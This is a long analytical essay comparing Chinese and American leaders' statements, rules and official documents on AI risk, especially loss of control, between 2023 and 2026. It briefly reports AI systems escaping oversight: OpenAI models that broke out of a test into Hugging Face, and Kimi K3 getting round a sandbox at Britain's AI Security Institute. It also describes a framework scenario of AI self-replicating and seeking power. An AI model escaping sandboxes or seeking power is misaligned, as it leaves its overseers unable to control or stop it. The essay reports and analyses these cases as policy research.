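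People who quote the speech tend to leave out those preceding words. One example is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. MIRI summarises Xi as warning that AI could escape human control, and its quotation replaces his request for "precise and effective" oversight with an ellipsis. In the original Chinese, Xi says officials must judge the *degree* of regulation precisely, which would caution them against regulating too much as well as too little. The shortened quotation is accurate, but it sounds more like a call to restrain AI than the whole passage does.

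### Ding Xuexiang's brakes and "gray rhino"

The meaning of Ding's remarks at Davos in January 2025 depends even more on context. In his prepared address, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism and Promoting Open and Inclusive Development* (2025), Ding described AI as one of several flourishing technologies whose opportunities countries should seize. He also said that poorer countries lacked AI and that he wanted to help them build it. He then listed climate change, food security and energy security as major global challenges, but not AI.

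Ding's famous lines came afterwards, when Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, asked him questions (China Daily, 2025). According to the official readout, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), the question was how AI and other innovations could better serve the well-being of humanity, not what dangers they posed.

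Ding began his answer with China's achievements. He said that China cooperated on science with more than 160 countries and regions, and that it wanted to stop innovation from becoming "a game reserved for rich countries and rich people". He then said that AI could drive development but also create risks, and that China was trying to balance development with security. He compared this to driving on an expressway, where a driver would not feel safe pressing the gas pedal without being sure that the brake worked. He went on to say that China was developing AI mainly to advance its economic transition and modernisation and to give its people a better life. He added that China would not join in "excessive international competition", that it already had robust regulation, and that it was confident of managing the technology well.

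In context, Ding meant that brakes let a driver go fast, and he implied that China's worked. People who fear losing control of AI usually argue instead that nobody has yet built brakes for a system much more capable than its operators.

In the last part of the answer, Ding said that governing AI was a challenge for the whole world and that it would turn into a "gray rhino", a large and visible danger that people ignore, if countries were left to descend into "disorderly competition". He then praised the United Nations' record on nuclear safety and biosecurity, and asked for strong rules that all countries would help to write. He said that with such rules, AI would be Ali Baba's treasure cave and not Pandora's box.

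The English versions of Ding's remarks describe the competition among nations as "disorderly" in the official readout, "reckless" in MIRI's quotation from a recording of the event, and "uncontrolled" in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese policy. China Daily's reporter wrote of a Pandora's box of "uncontrollable risks", but Ding doesn't use that phrase in either the readout or the Geopolitechs version. Someone who read only the newspaper's article could easily think he had warned of uncontrollable AI.

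Ding warned of unregulated competition between states. There is some support for reading this as a warning about losing control of AI, because his comparison with nuclear and biological dangers suggests he thought the harm could be very great, and a race could leave governments with systems they can't control. But he did not make that argument. A country behind in the race, as China was then, would also have good reason to want rules against racing even if its leaders didn't believe AI could escape human control.

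### How specialists read the April 2025 session

Three months after Davos, Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. Writing about a week later, the contributors to DigiChina's first forum disagreed over whether his remarks were much of a change.

Scott Singer called the statement Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far, and expected new regulation soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, who are affiliated with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, agreed that the adjective was new. They were also struck that the readout had a whole paragraph on safety, since documents at this level often include only a sentence or two. But in their view Xi had put more emphasis on existing policy without changing its direction. Because he had mentioned no particular technology or scenario, they could say only that it was plausible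 that the Politburo had discussed the dangers of the most advanced AI.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University found the continuity more notable. The readout did not mention large language models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. The expert who lectured the Politburo, Zheng Nanning, specializes in computer vision and pattern recognition, not the kind of AI that was advancing fastest. Toner acknowledged that the leaders might know more about recent developments than they chose to show.

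Other contributors thought safety was not the main point. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute believed Chinese leaders saw falling behind the United States as the existential threat, and he pointed to Xi's call for mastery of high-end chips. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, took the session as evidence that Beijing hoped to win by spreading AI through the economy and was not racing towards AGI. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute disputed the common belief that the Party would never permit a superhuman intelligence it could not control, and expected officials to support AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

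Singer and Loke even disagree about Xi's statement that AI could be a "global public good". Singer traced the phrase to statements such as one from a 2024 Venice meeting of Chinese and Western scientists worried about AI, which would mean that the scientists had influenced Xi's language. Loke associated it with help for developing countries. In Shanghai in 2026, Xi spoke of "international public goods" and gave mostly training and cooperation programmes as examples, which supports Loke's reading.

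On the larger question, the April 2025 wording by itself supports Toner. Xi's October 2023 *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative) had already described the risks of AI as hard to foresee, and "unprecedented" goes only slightly further. The January 2026 speech gives some retrospective support to Wagner and Zhou. In April Xi had asked for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. In January he asked for the same three things, and this time the first risk he listed was technology out of control. He may already have had that risk in mind in April, or his advisers may have added it in the next nine months.

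### The same leaders at home and abroad

A common objection is that Chinese leaders' remarks about AI safety are stock phrases meant for foreign audiences. If so, the remarks should be missing or much weaker when those leaders speak to Chinese officials.

Xi gave two speeches nine days apart in July 2026 that allow a fairly direct comparison. On 8 July he addressed about 4,300 people in Beijing, most of them scientists and officials. Hubei Daily (2026) printed the full Chinese text. The last of the six tasks he set out was to strengthen the governance of ethics and *anquan* in science. In discussing it, he said that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was becoming increasingly apparent as they spread. Trivium China, a firm that analyses Chinese policy, judged in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) that his tone had moved from "might go wrong" to "is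 going wrong".

Xi's wording was blunter than anything in the English account. Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026) omits the phrase "double-edged sword" and does not mention AI in the passage on ethics and security. Xinhua's Chinese news summary also omits the phrase, so the editors probably cut it for length, not to hide it from foreigners. Within a week, Chinese readers could buy the full speech as a booklet published by the People's Publishing House, according to Xinhua's *Xi's speech at national sci-tech conference published* (2026).

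The Party also used its safety language at home first. Xi asked the Politburo for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in April 2025 and again in January 2026, and only later repeated the request to foreign guests in Shanghai, in nearly the same words. He also used the phrase "technology out of control" with the Politburo, and the first public readout omitted it. If he had wanted only to impress foreigners, he would have had no reason to use the phrase in private and then leave it out of the readout.

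But how much attention leaders give to risk varies with the audience. In the Beijing speech, ethics and safety take up about 7 percent of the text. Nearly all the rest is about research capacity, industry, young scientists, funding and technological self-reliance, and there is no mention of aid for poorer countries. The January speech has a single sentence on risk, about 5 percent of its length.

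In the official English text of the Shanghai keynote, about 14 percent of the words concern risk or control, 20 percent growth and industry, and 24 percent cooperation and aid for poorer countries. The rest is greetings, remarks on culture and general appeals for global governance. Xi did not mention self-reliance. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and said China would help 30 countries use its AI system for weather warnings.

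Ding's prepared address at Davos and his answer to Schwab there differ even more. None of the address is about the dangers of AI, while roughly half of the answer is about risks and rules, and about a third is about China's achievements and its sharing of technology. At home, he too has emphasized other subjects. In July 2026, according to China's State Council, he urged members of the two national academies to pursue self-reliance and to use AI to speed up scientific discovery. The April 2025 readout falls somewhere in between. It has one paragraph on safety and a final paragraph on international cooperation and poorer countries, and much of the rest is about chips, software and the use of AI in industry.

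Xi also has diplomatic reasons to talk about safety abroad. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) noted that heads of state and government attended the Shanghai conference, and one attendee told Fortune (2026) that the speech signaled that developing countries could rely on China. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina's second forum that Chinese leaders had more to gain from sharing foreign concerns now that their companies' models were approaching the best American ones. Lu still saw a "subtle but meaningful" shift across both July speeches, because leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it only in passing. Xi did leave it to the end in Beijing, but he gave it two full paragraphs. In Shanghai, he followed his sentence on human control by asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint that China often makes about American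 technology restrictions.

The objection is therefore only partly right. Chinese leaders say more about AI risk to foreigners, and Xi's one explicit reference to losing control of AI was in a keynote speech to an international audience. But they also raise safety with their own officials, who have to act on what they hear. State television also devoted a programme to the speech for Chinese viewers the next day, with Xue Lan among the commentators, according to an English version published by Fudan University. We can't tell from the domestic texts how much the leaders fear loss of control rather than the many other things that *anquan* covers.

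Enthusiasm for AI is much easier to find in leaders' domestic statements. In January 2026 Xi told ministers that AI was an "epoch-making" technological transformation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). The most vivid Chinese warning came from a diplomat, Zhang Jun, who told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press the stop button, in remarks that MIRI quotes. Speaking in Shanghai, Xi compared AI to a fine steed that he wanted to gallop "with both speed and stability".

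## What American presidents and vice presidents have said

Joe Biden talked about the dangers of AI more consistently than Donald Trump has. But most of the dangers he named were things people might do with AI, such as cloning a voice or designing a pathogen. Biden came close to describing loss of control in two well-known speeches in 2023. Trump called AI dangerous while running for president in 2024, but mostly promoted it once in office, though he still mentioned danger now and then.

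The table covers the main public statements by the two presidents and their vice presidents, Kamala Harris and JD Vance, and leaves out what they told Xi Jinping in meetings.

| Date | Speaker and audience | Words | Risk meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2023 | Biden to reporters, White House | "It could be" (dangerous) | Unspecified |
| 1 June 2023 | Biden to Air Force graduates, Colorado | "overtake human thinking and planning" | Close to loss of control, as a worry of scientists |
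| 19 September 2023 | Biden to the UN General Assembly | "having it govern us" | Close to loss of control |
| 1 November 2023 | Harris to an invited audience, London | "existential threats of AI" | Misuse |
| February 2024 | Trump to Fox Business | "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" | Misuse, mainly fake videos |
| June 2024 | Trump to a podcast host | "alarming" | Misuse, and rivalry with China |
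| 24 September 2024 | Biden to the UN General Assembly | "from deepfakes to disinformation to novel pathogens to bioweapons" | Misuse |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance to an AI summit, Paris | "hand-wringing about safety" | Overregulation, and misuse by hostile states |
| May 2025 | Vance to *The New York Times*, Rome | "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." | Rivalry with China |
| 23 September 2025 | Trump to the UN General Assembly | "it also can be dangerous" | Unspecified |
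| 22 September 2026 | Trump to the UN General Assembly | "globalist scheme" | Foreign control of American AI |
| 20 November 2026 | Trump to reporters, White House | "it may be too super" | Unspecified, perhaps excessive capability |

### Biden and Harris

Biden's early remarks were cautious and general. When a reporter asked in April 2023 whether AI was dangerous, he said it remained to be seen. A month later he dropped in on a White House meeting with the heads of four AI companies and told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger".

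Biden was more specific that June, when he told Air Force Academy graduates that he had met leading AI scientists in the Oval Office and that some were very worried that AI could overtake human thinking and planning. He himself said only that there was a lot to deal with. In September he told the UN General Assembly that countries had to govern AI and not end up "having it govern us". This was the closest he came to stating the worry as his own, but it may have been only a speechwriter's flourish, since he did not explain how AI might come to govern anyone.

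After that, Biden talked mostly about misuse. His main executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, mentioned models that evade human control through deception, but his speech at the signing focused on more familiar harms. He described scammers who could copy a voice from a three-second recording, hackers who could use AI to find flaws in software, and a deepfake of himself that had made him wonder when he had said such a thing. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press at the time that Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI, and that it had given him more to worry about. Biden had at least encountered the idea of runaway AI, but an aide's anecdote about a film is weak evidence of what he believed.

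Harris went to London two days after the signing, as the Bletchley Park summit opened. Her use of "existential" in her speech there can mislead, because her examples of how AI could endanger "the very existence of humanity" were AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons. Both require a person who intends harm, unlike Geoffrey Hinton's worry about AI escaping control. She then asked whether a threat was not also existential for an older man who lost his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a father in prison because of biased facial recognition. The following March, she announced rules for federal agencies. Her example was a veterans' hospital that would have to show its diagnostic AI was not racially biased.

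Biden used his gravest language about AI in his last UN speech as president, in September 2024. He said there might be "no greater test of our leadership" than how the assembly dealt with AI, and admitted that nobody knew how it would evolve. Yet each of the four dangers he listed was or could be a form of misuse. He then asked how the world should govern AI, and whether it would support human dignity or give dictators "more powerful shackles". He made similar points in his farewell address in January 2025, when he called AI perhaps the most consequential technology of all time and warned of threats to rights, privacy, jobs and national defence.

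Biden or Harris discussed AI risk on ten prominent occasions, including the 2024 State of the Union address, in which Biden asked Congress to ban AI voice impersonations. They referred loosely to loss of control on two of them. A search of every speech might turn up a few more, but it would probably not change the proportions much, because fraud, bias and deepfakes were the harms that voters already recognised.

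### Trump as a candidate

Trump's most quoted warning about AI dates from February 2024, when he told Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business that it was maybe the most dangerous thing out there because there was "no real solution". He had seen a fake video of himself endorsing a product, could hardly tell it from the real thing, and worried that such fakes could lead to war. He wanted something done quickly. His answer doesn't show that he once feared runaway AI and later stopped, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that.

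Biden had told almost the same story four months earlier, and the two men seem to have worried about much the same thing.

Trump was already combining worry about AI with a call to compete with China seven months before he returned to office. Speaking in June 2024 to Logan Paul, a wrestler and podcast host, he agreed that AI was alarming and talked again about fakes, but he also marvelled at a speech that AI had written for him. He argued that since AI was coming anyway, the United States had to take the lead over China, which would require enormous amounts of electricity.

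### Vance in Paris and Rome

The best evidence that the US government changed its mind is the speech Vance gave to heads of government and company leaders in Paris on 11 February 2025, at the third of the summits that began at Bletchley Park. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and argued that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also argued that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would protect the public or the company.

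In the speech, Vance rejected the safety agenda of 2023 and its supporters. He said much less about whether the underlying risks were real. He named some dangers: authoritarian governments using AI for surveillance and propaganda, the theft of American technology, and political bias in models. He also said that not all safety concerns would be abandoned. But he did not mention loss of control, though the speech was an obvious opportunity for a vice president who took it seriously to do so.

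Vance sounded different three months later, when Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* asked him about AI in a long interview in Rome. Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, an American forecast with two versions, one of which has a race with China ending with AI wiping out humanity. Most of what he volunteered was about social harm. He expected less damage to jobs than many people feared, and worried more about what chatbots might do to friendship and dating among young people. He thought the American government was poorly equipped to give moral leadership on AI and hoped that Pope Leo would.

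Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves enslaved to Chinese AI.

Vance objected that stopping might be worse than carrying on, but he did not call the scenario silly. His answer is better evidence of what he thinks than the Paris speech, because he was responding to a direct question about loss of control without a prepared text. It still shows only that he had considered the possibility and that it worried him less than Chinese dominance did.

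### Trump as president

Trump's prepared speeches on AI have mostly been about winning. In July 2025 he told executives and officials in Washington that AI was like a baby that had to be allowed to thrive, and that the country could not stop it with "foolish rules". In December he signed an order to override state regulation of AI (the transcription company Rev recorded the signing in *AI Executive Order*).

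Even so, Trump sometimes mentioned danger. At the UN in September 2025, he proposed an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons, and said AI could be one of the great things ever but could also be dangerous. Flying home from Beijing in May 2026, he told reporters that he and Xi had talked about guardrails. When someone asked which ones, he answered "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). If he had a particular danger in mind, he would probably have named it. He had opened the conversation with Boeing's aircraft orders, according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026).

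Trump was at his most dismissive in September 2026, when several heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown. He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). A week later, he mocked people who had said "We'll all be dead" and insisted that robots would not be attacking humans any time soon (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*). Unlike most of his remarks, this one is clearly about loss of control, or at least the version of it shown in films.

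He addressed the UN the next day, saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026) reports that he also promised to encourage the technology and not rein it in. Trump was objecting to control by foreigners and international bodies. That objection is compatible with fearing AI, but nothing in the reports of the speech suggests that he did.

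On 29 September, Trump had lunch with AI industry leaders. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Anthropic's Dario Amodei spoke to reporters alongside him afterwards. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) reports that Trump stressed self-regulation over government rules, and names Huang and David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, as his advisers on the subject. The transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026) begins with a reporter asking who should be held accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking. Nobody would have asked Biden that in 2023, but by the autumn of 2026 agents had done such things, and Trump had to expect questions about them even though he preferred to talk about investment.

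### "It may be too super"

Trump's November remark best fits a worry about AI itself. He had just returned from Shenzhen, where he had met Xi and also held three-way talks with Xi and Vladimir Putin. At a White House press conference on 20 November, he presented the trip as a success, but Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, judged that he offered few results beyond a joint statement of unity on some issues. At the press conference he also made the remark about superintelligence and the promise of "some joint guardrails" that jacquesthibs quotes.

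These words commit Trump to very little. "Some joint guardrails" states an intention but names no rule, date or agency to carry it out. "It may be too super" commits him to even less. He allows that AI might become too capable, but doesn't say how capable would be too much or what he would do about it. In neither remark does he promise a slowdown or withdraw his warning to Asia-Pacific leaders the day before against controlling and stifling the technology. The only specific point was the agreement Bessent reported on keeping humans involved in military decisions, which would leave the companies free to build whatever they like.

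The phrase is also ambiguous. Trump's administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", so he may have meant that AI in general is becoming too powerful, or that the most advanced future systems would be. He may also have been making a pun on his own term.

The remark may be more than a passing joke, because Trump had used the phrase before. On 15 October, the Russian state outlet RT reported that he had called for AI not to become "too super", in *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026) ("Trump urges that AI not be allowed to become 'too super'"). If RT's translation is right, the October version was stronger, because he was asking for this to be prevented. The earlier date also means he didn't get the idea from Xi in Shenzhen, though the two had discussed AI in Washington in September. In 2024, Trump had been afraid of what people would do with fake videos.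 "Too super" describes a danger from the system's own capability, which is a small step towards the worry of people like Hinton.

### Did Washington stop worrying?

The common summary is that the US government worried about losing control of AI under Biden and stopped worrying under Trump. The two presidents' four annual speeches to the UN General Assembly, from September 2023 to September 2026, allow a reasonably fair test of that claim.

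In 2023, Biden said that people must govern AI and not the reverse. In 2024 he said more about risk, but every example he gave was of misuse. In 2025, Trump spent half a sentence on danger, and in 2026 he attacked the idea of global control. Presidential talk about AI risk fell sharply between 2024 and 2026. Talk about loss of control was never common, and it had already faded by 2024, while Biden was still president.

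The UN speeches probably exaggerate the contrast between Biden and Trump, because Biden liked international institutions and wanted the assembly to write rules, while Trump distrusts them and would have objected to a global scheme for almost anything. But speeches at home show a similar difference, and Vance's speech in Paris shows a sharper one. The summary is right about how much presidents and vice presidents said about AI risk up to September 2026. It is wrong if it means Biden often warned about losing control of AI, and the October and November remarks have made it somewhat out of date.

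Trump has called AI both dangerous and essential since 2024, and his emphasis seems to have varied more than his underlying view has changed. The emphasis depends partly on his audience. He mostly talks to executives and foreign governments about growth and freedom from rules, and is more likely to tell interviewers that AI is scary. But he doesn't follow this pattern consistently. He mentioned danger at the UN in 2025, and some of his most scornful remarks in September 2026 came in answer to questions about the companies' warnings. Those warnings may explain his scorn, because admitting any fear by then would have strengthened the case for a slowdown, which he opposed.

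Whether Xi or the American president sounded more worried depends heavily on the date. As far as is known, Biden's UN remark in September 2023 was more pointed than anything Xi had said in public by then, since Xi's word "controllable" can mean many things. In 2026, Xi plainly sounded more worried than Trump. In prepared speeches to international audiences, Xi asked his audience in July to forestall loss of control, and Trump said in September that he would not let anyone control AI from abroad.

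### Staying ahead as a safety policy

American officials reply that keeping ahead of China is itself a way to keep AI safe. The idea predates Trump's return to office. Biden said in his farewell address that AI must be safe and, immediately afterward, that America, not China, must lead the world in it. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the need to stay ahead of China as a rare belief that the two presidents shared, and blamed it for the federal government's lack of interest in regulating AI.

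The argument starts from the claim that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever the United States does, so American restraint would only change who builds it. The leading developer meets each new danger first and decides how to test a model and whether to release it. If a model behaves strangely in testing, a company that is a year ahead can stop for six months and still be first, while one that is level with its rival would fall behind if it stopped. On this view, a close race is the most dangerous situation, and a large American lead would make caution possible.

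Sacks defined winning as a world that "consolidates around the American tech stack", meaning that other countries would run on American chips and models. Washington would then have some say over how they use AI, and could cut off a reckless customer. Another official, Bessent, spoke about defence against Chinese models, which he said cyberattackers were using, according to AsiaOne. Supporters could also point out that worried employees can speak out more safely in the United States than in China.

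This is a serious argument, and Vance gave a version of it in Rome when he was considering AI that had got out of control. But an official who had never thought about loss of control would also talk about beating China, so such talk alone doesn't show whether an official is worried about it.

The argument works best against misuse and Chinese dominance. A better American model can help to find and repair the flaws that a hostile model would exploit. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because a system that its makers can't stop is about as dangerous whether it is built in the United States or China. In that case, it depends almost entirely on the leader using its lead to slow down when it needs to. An official who believed this would want to say roughly how large a lead is enough and what would justify giving up some of it. Bessent told CNBC in November that China was "probably many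 years behind" in building its own set of chips and related technology. China's models are much closer to American ones than its chips are, so the gap in chips does not amount to a lead of many years in AI. Still, in September he had ruled out a pause because China would not join one, and neither he nor Trump has said how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down.

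## What rules and official documents show in each country

Rules are usually better evidence of worry than speeches, because officials who make them have to settle the wording, assign the work and sometimes overrule companies that object. Institutional concern is worry that shows in rules, standards, budgets, testing bodies and emergency plans. China's looks strong at first. In 2024 an official Chinese committee described AI trying to seize control from humans, in more vivid terms than any American executive order has used.

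Rules and official documents can also be misleading evidence of how much leaders worry about losing control of AI. Some of the most alarming Chinese documents aren't binding, and a binding rule is weak evidence of concern if officials don't enforce it. A rule may also address a different risk. Both governments now watch the release of powerful models closely, but China's binding rules are mostly about what the models might write, while American officials seem to care mostly about who might misuse them.

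### China's safety framework and its revision

The clearest Chinese description of loss of control comes from National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes many of China's technical standards for AI and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, including biased training data, leaked personal information and foreign export restrictions on chips. The last is the risk of "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future".

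TC260 published a revised version in September 2025. The scenario takes up one sentence in each version, and most of the wording is the same. In both, AI obtains outside resources by itself, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with humans for control. The 2025 sentence, which China Daily quoted in English, adds at the start that AI may go through sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence.

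Most of these steps would make a system harder to stop. AI with its own servers or money no longer depends on its operators for them, and AI that has copied itself keeps running when somebody shuts down the original. A sudden leap would undermine developers' earlier tests, because a model that passed them could soon be far more capable. This is close to an intelligence explosion, although the sentence doesn't give AI improving itself as the cause of the leap. Self-awareness doesn't fit with the rest of the list, because a system would not need to be conscious to escape.

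TC260 added the leap in 2025, but it didn't weaken its wording about the risk, although the English versions make it look that way. The official translation of 2024 has "there is a risk" of AI doing these things, while the 2025 sentence has "it cannot be excluded". The Chinese text of 2024 already contained the weaker wording, as the account in The Straits Times shows, but the translator left it out.

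TC260 was much vaguer in 2024 about what to do. Its framework pairs every risk with technical countermeasures, but it lists only one for loss of control: AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and similar fields should have efficient emergency controls. These might help if a system running a power grid went wrong, but they would have done little about the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because those models escaped from a test inside a company. Some of TC260's recommendations for AI risks in general are more useful. Developers should regularly test models in sandboxes, which are computing environments cut off from the outside, and service providers should report incidents. TC260 also recommended emergency plans and drills. It wanted a register of AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning power, but it did not set the level.

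The revision is better on this point. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) highlights its new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. The first is human control, under which people should keep the final decision at critical stages. TC260 proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control", a quick way to cut a system off, for "extreme situations". The revision also adds the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary that the Cyberspace Administration later posted on its website said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

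TC260 also introduced a way of grading risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five grades from "low" to "extremely serious", based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A regulator who gave weight to a system's intelligence could impose stricter rules on a very capable model even if its ordinary uses were harmless. This would be a step towards supervising the risk of losing control, but each industry's regulator has to decide how to apply the grades.

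Even within these two documents, "loss of control" also covers accidents and misuse, so counting the phrase is not a reliable way to measure concern about losing control of AI. In 2024 TC260 also used it for self-driving cars and medical systems that fail because of improper use or an attack. In 2025 it used "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to mean that terrorists might learn from AI how to make them.

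### Which Chinese rules bind companies

Neither version of the framework is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is also only guidance. They expect the Chinese framework to have more effect, because China turns guidance into binding standards and regulations much faster than the United States does.

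Their evidence is what happened after the framework's first version. In January 2025, four months after publishing it, TC260 released a draft roadmap of the technical standards needed to carry it out. By October, regulators had finished the standards on labelling AI-generated content and put them into effect. TC260 also invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks ten days after it released the revised framework. The framework can therefore lead to rules quickly, but the first standards to take effect dealt with content, which has always been the main concern of China's binding AI rules. Sheehan and Singer doubt that this priority will change, though they see the attention to weapons and loss of control as an attempt to prepare for larger dangers.

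China's main binding rule on chatbots, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, requires a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this gives the Cyberspace Administration a say over which models reach Chinese users. The assessment follows the kind of question bank described earlier, in which political content comes first. A model that could copy itself to another server would have no obvious reason to fail if it answered every political question correctly.

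Broader legal texts mention AI risk but don't add a test. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The national emergency plan, which the Party and the State Council revised in early 2025, lists AI *anquan* alongside cybersecurity. The plan is an important document, but the term could cover a wave of deepfakes or an attack on a hospital's software just as well as runaway AI, which is what many people who cite the plan assume it means.

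China's most specific rules on AI that acts by itself are the May 2026 guidelines on agents, which the Cyberspace Administration issued with other bodies. Agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, so they are the systems most likely to do something their operators did not intend. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines tell developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software flaws.

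This is closer to loss of control in the strict sense than anything in the chatbot rules. An agent that ignores an instruction to stop is a small example of it, and the ability to interrupt an agent is the right thing to ask for. But the other items on the list suggest a more ordinary concern, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files or that a hacker has taken over. Guidelines also rank below regulations, and a call to improve an ability is hard to enforce because a company can always show a small improvement.

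No published national rule requires a Chinese developer to test a model for loss of control before releasing it. Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors and, according to The Straits Times, also envisage outside bodies and security researchers testing open models. Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but Chinese officials have not. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the limits of a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute published the finding, though Chinese law had not required anyone to look for such behaviour. Chinese assessors may have found the same thing without publishing it, but Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's testing for the most serious risks lagged behind America's.

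This may change. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

### Who the framework is for

The framework is voluntary, so its value as evidence depends partly on whom TC260 wrote it for. If TC260 wrote it for foreigners, the loss-of-control passage could be diplomacy. There is some evidence that it did. TC260 published official English translations of both versions, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* quotes aims such as governance that "transcends borders, sectors, and industries".

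Sheehan and Singer argue persuasively that the main audience is Chinese. The Cyberspace Administration released the revision during the annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, rather than waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, where Chinese diplomats presented a plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. Alibaba, Huawei and leading laboratories helped with the drafting, which would be a lot of effort for a text meant for foreigners. The first version also led to Chinese standards.

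Knowing that a document was written for a domestic audience doesn't tell us which risks that audience cares about. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put political security first in an essay in the regulator's own journal. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he did not accuse anyone of having used them against China. Both fears concern what people might do with AI that works as intended. The minister probably has more influence than a technical committee on how officials enforce AI rules, so his priorities are a reason to doubt that the last of TC260's 26 risks will be among the first to get a binding test.

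Sheehan and Singer reached a similar judgment about policy as a whole. As of October 2025, they thought Chinese leaders prioritized development over risk in both words and practice, and they described most earlier talk of safety as symbolic. They thought the revision's technical detail might be a sign that this was changing.

### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* printed the strongest language about losing control of AI to appear in any high-ranking Chinese publication. The byline, Qing Yuan (青原), gives no title or employer. Party outlets often run collective commentary under pen names, and this may be an example, so outsiders can't tell whether the writer was a scientist, an editor or a committee.

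Most of Qing Yuan's essay is about international rules. The first part explains that AI is hard to govern because it keeps changing, its risks cross borders, poor countries have been left behind, and societies disagree about ethics. In the second, Qing Yuan complains that international talks take years, that too many forums overlap, and that certain countries impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. The third part contains the recommendations.

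The warning comes in the passage on risks that cross borders, after fake recordings of politicians, attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan calls it "more alarming" (更令人警惕) that frontier models, the most capable ones, already show signs of breaking away from human constraints, that AI could develop unexpected goals during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), and that there might even be major risks to human survival. A little earlier, Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents are already evolving by themselves in ways that make the limits of their abilities hard to predict with existing methods.

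Qing Yuan presents the signs of escape as a fact and the rest as a possibility. The essay gives no example of an escape, but the most likely one is the break-in at Hugging Face. Zhong Yan had written about the break-in on the journal's website in July, and explained the danger with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the planet into them.

The warning about frontier models takes up about 2 percent of the essay, and the recommendations are weaker than the warning. Qing Yuan calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, as Xi had in Shanghai in nearly the same words. The essay also calls for safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, but does not identify any. It says industry should have reasonable room to experiment, and researchers should develop open-source tools for spotting risks, tracing software flaws and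 detecting deepfakes. It does not call for a slowdown, a limit on training or a compulsory test.

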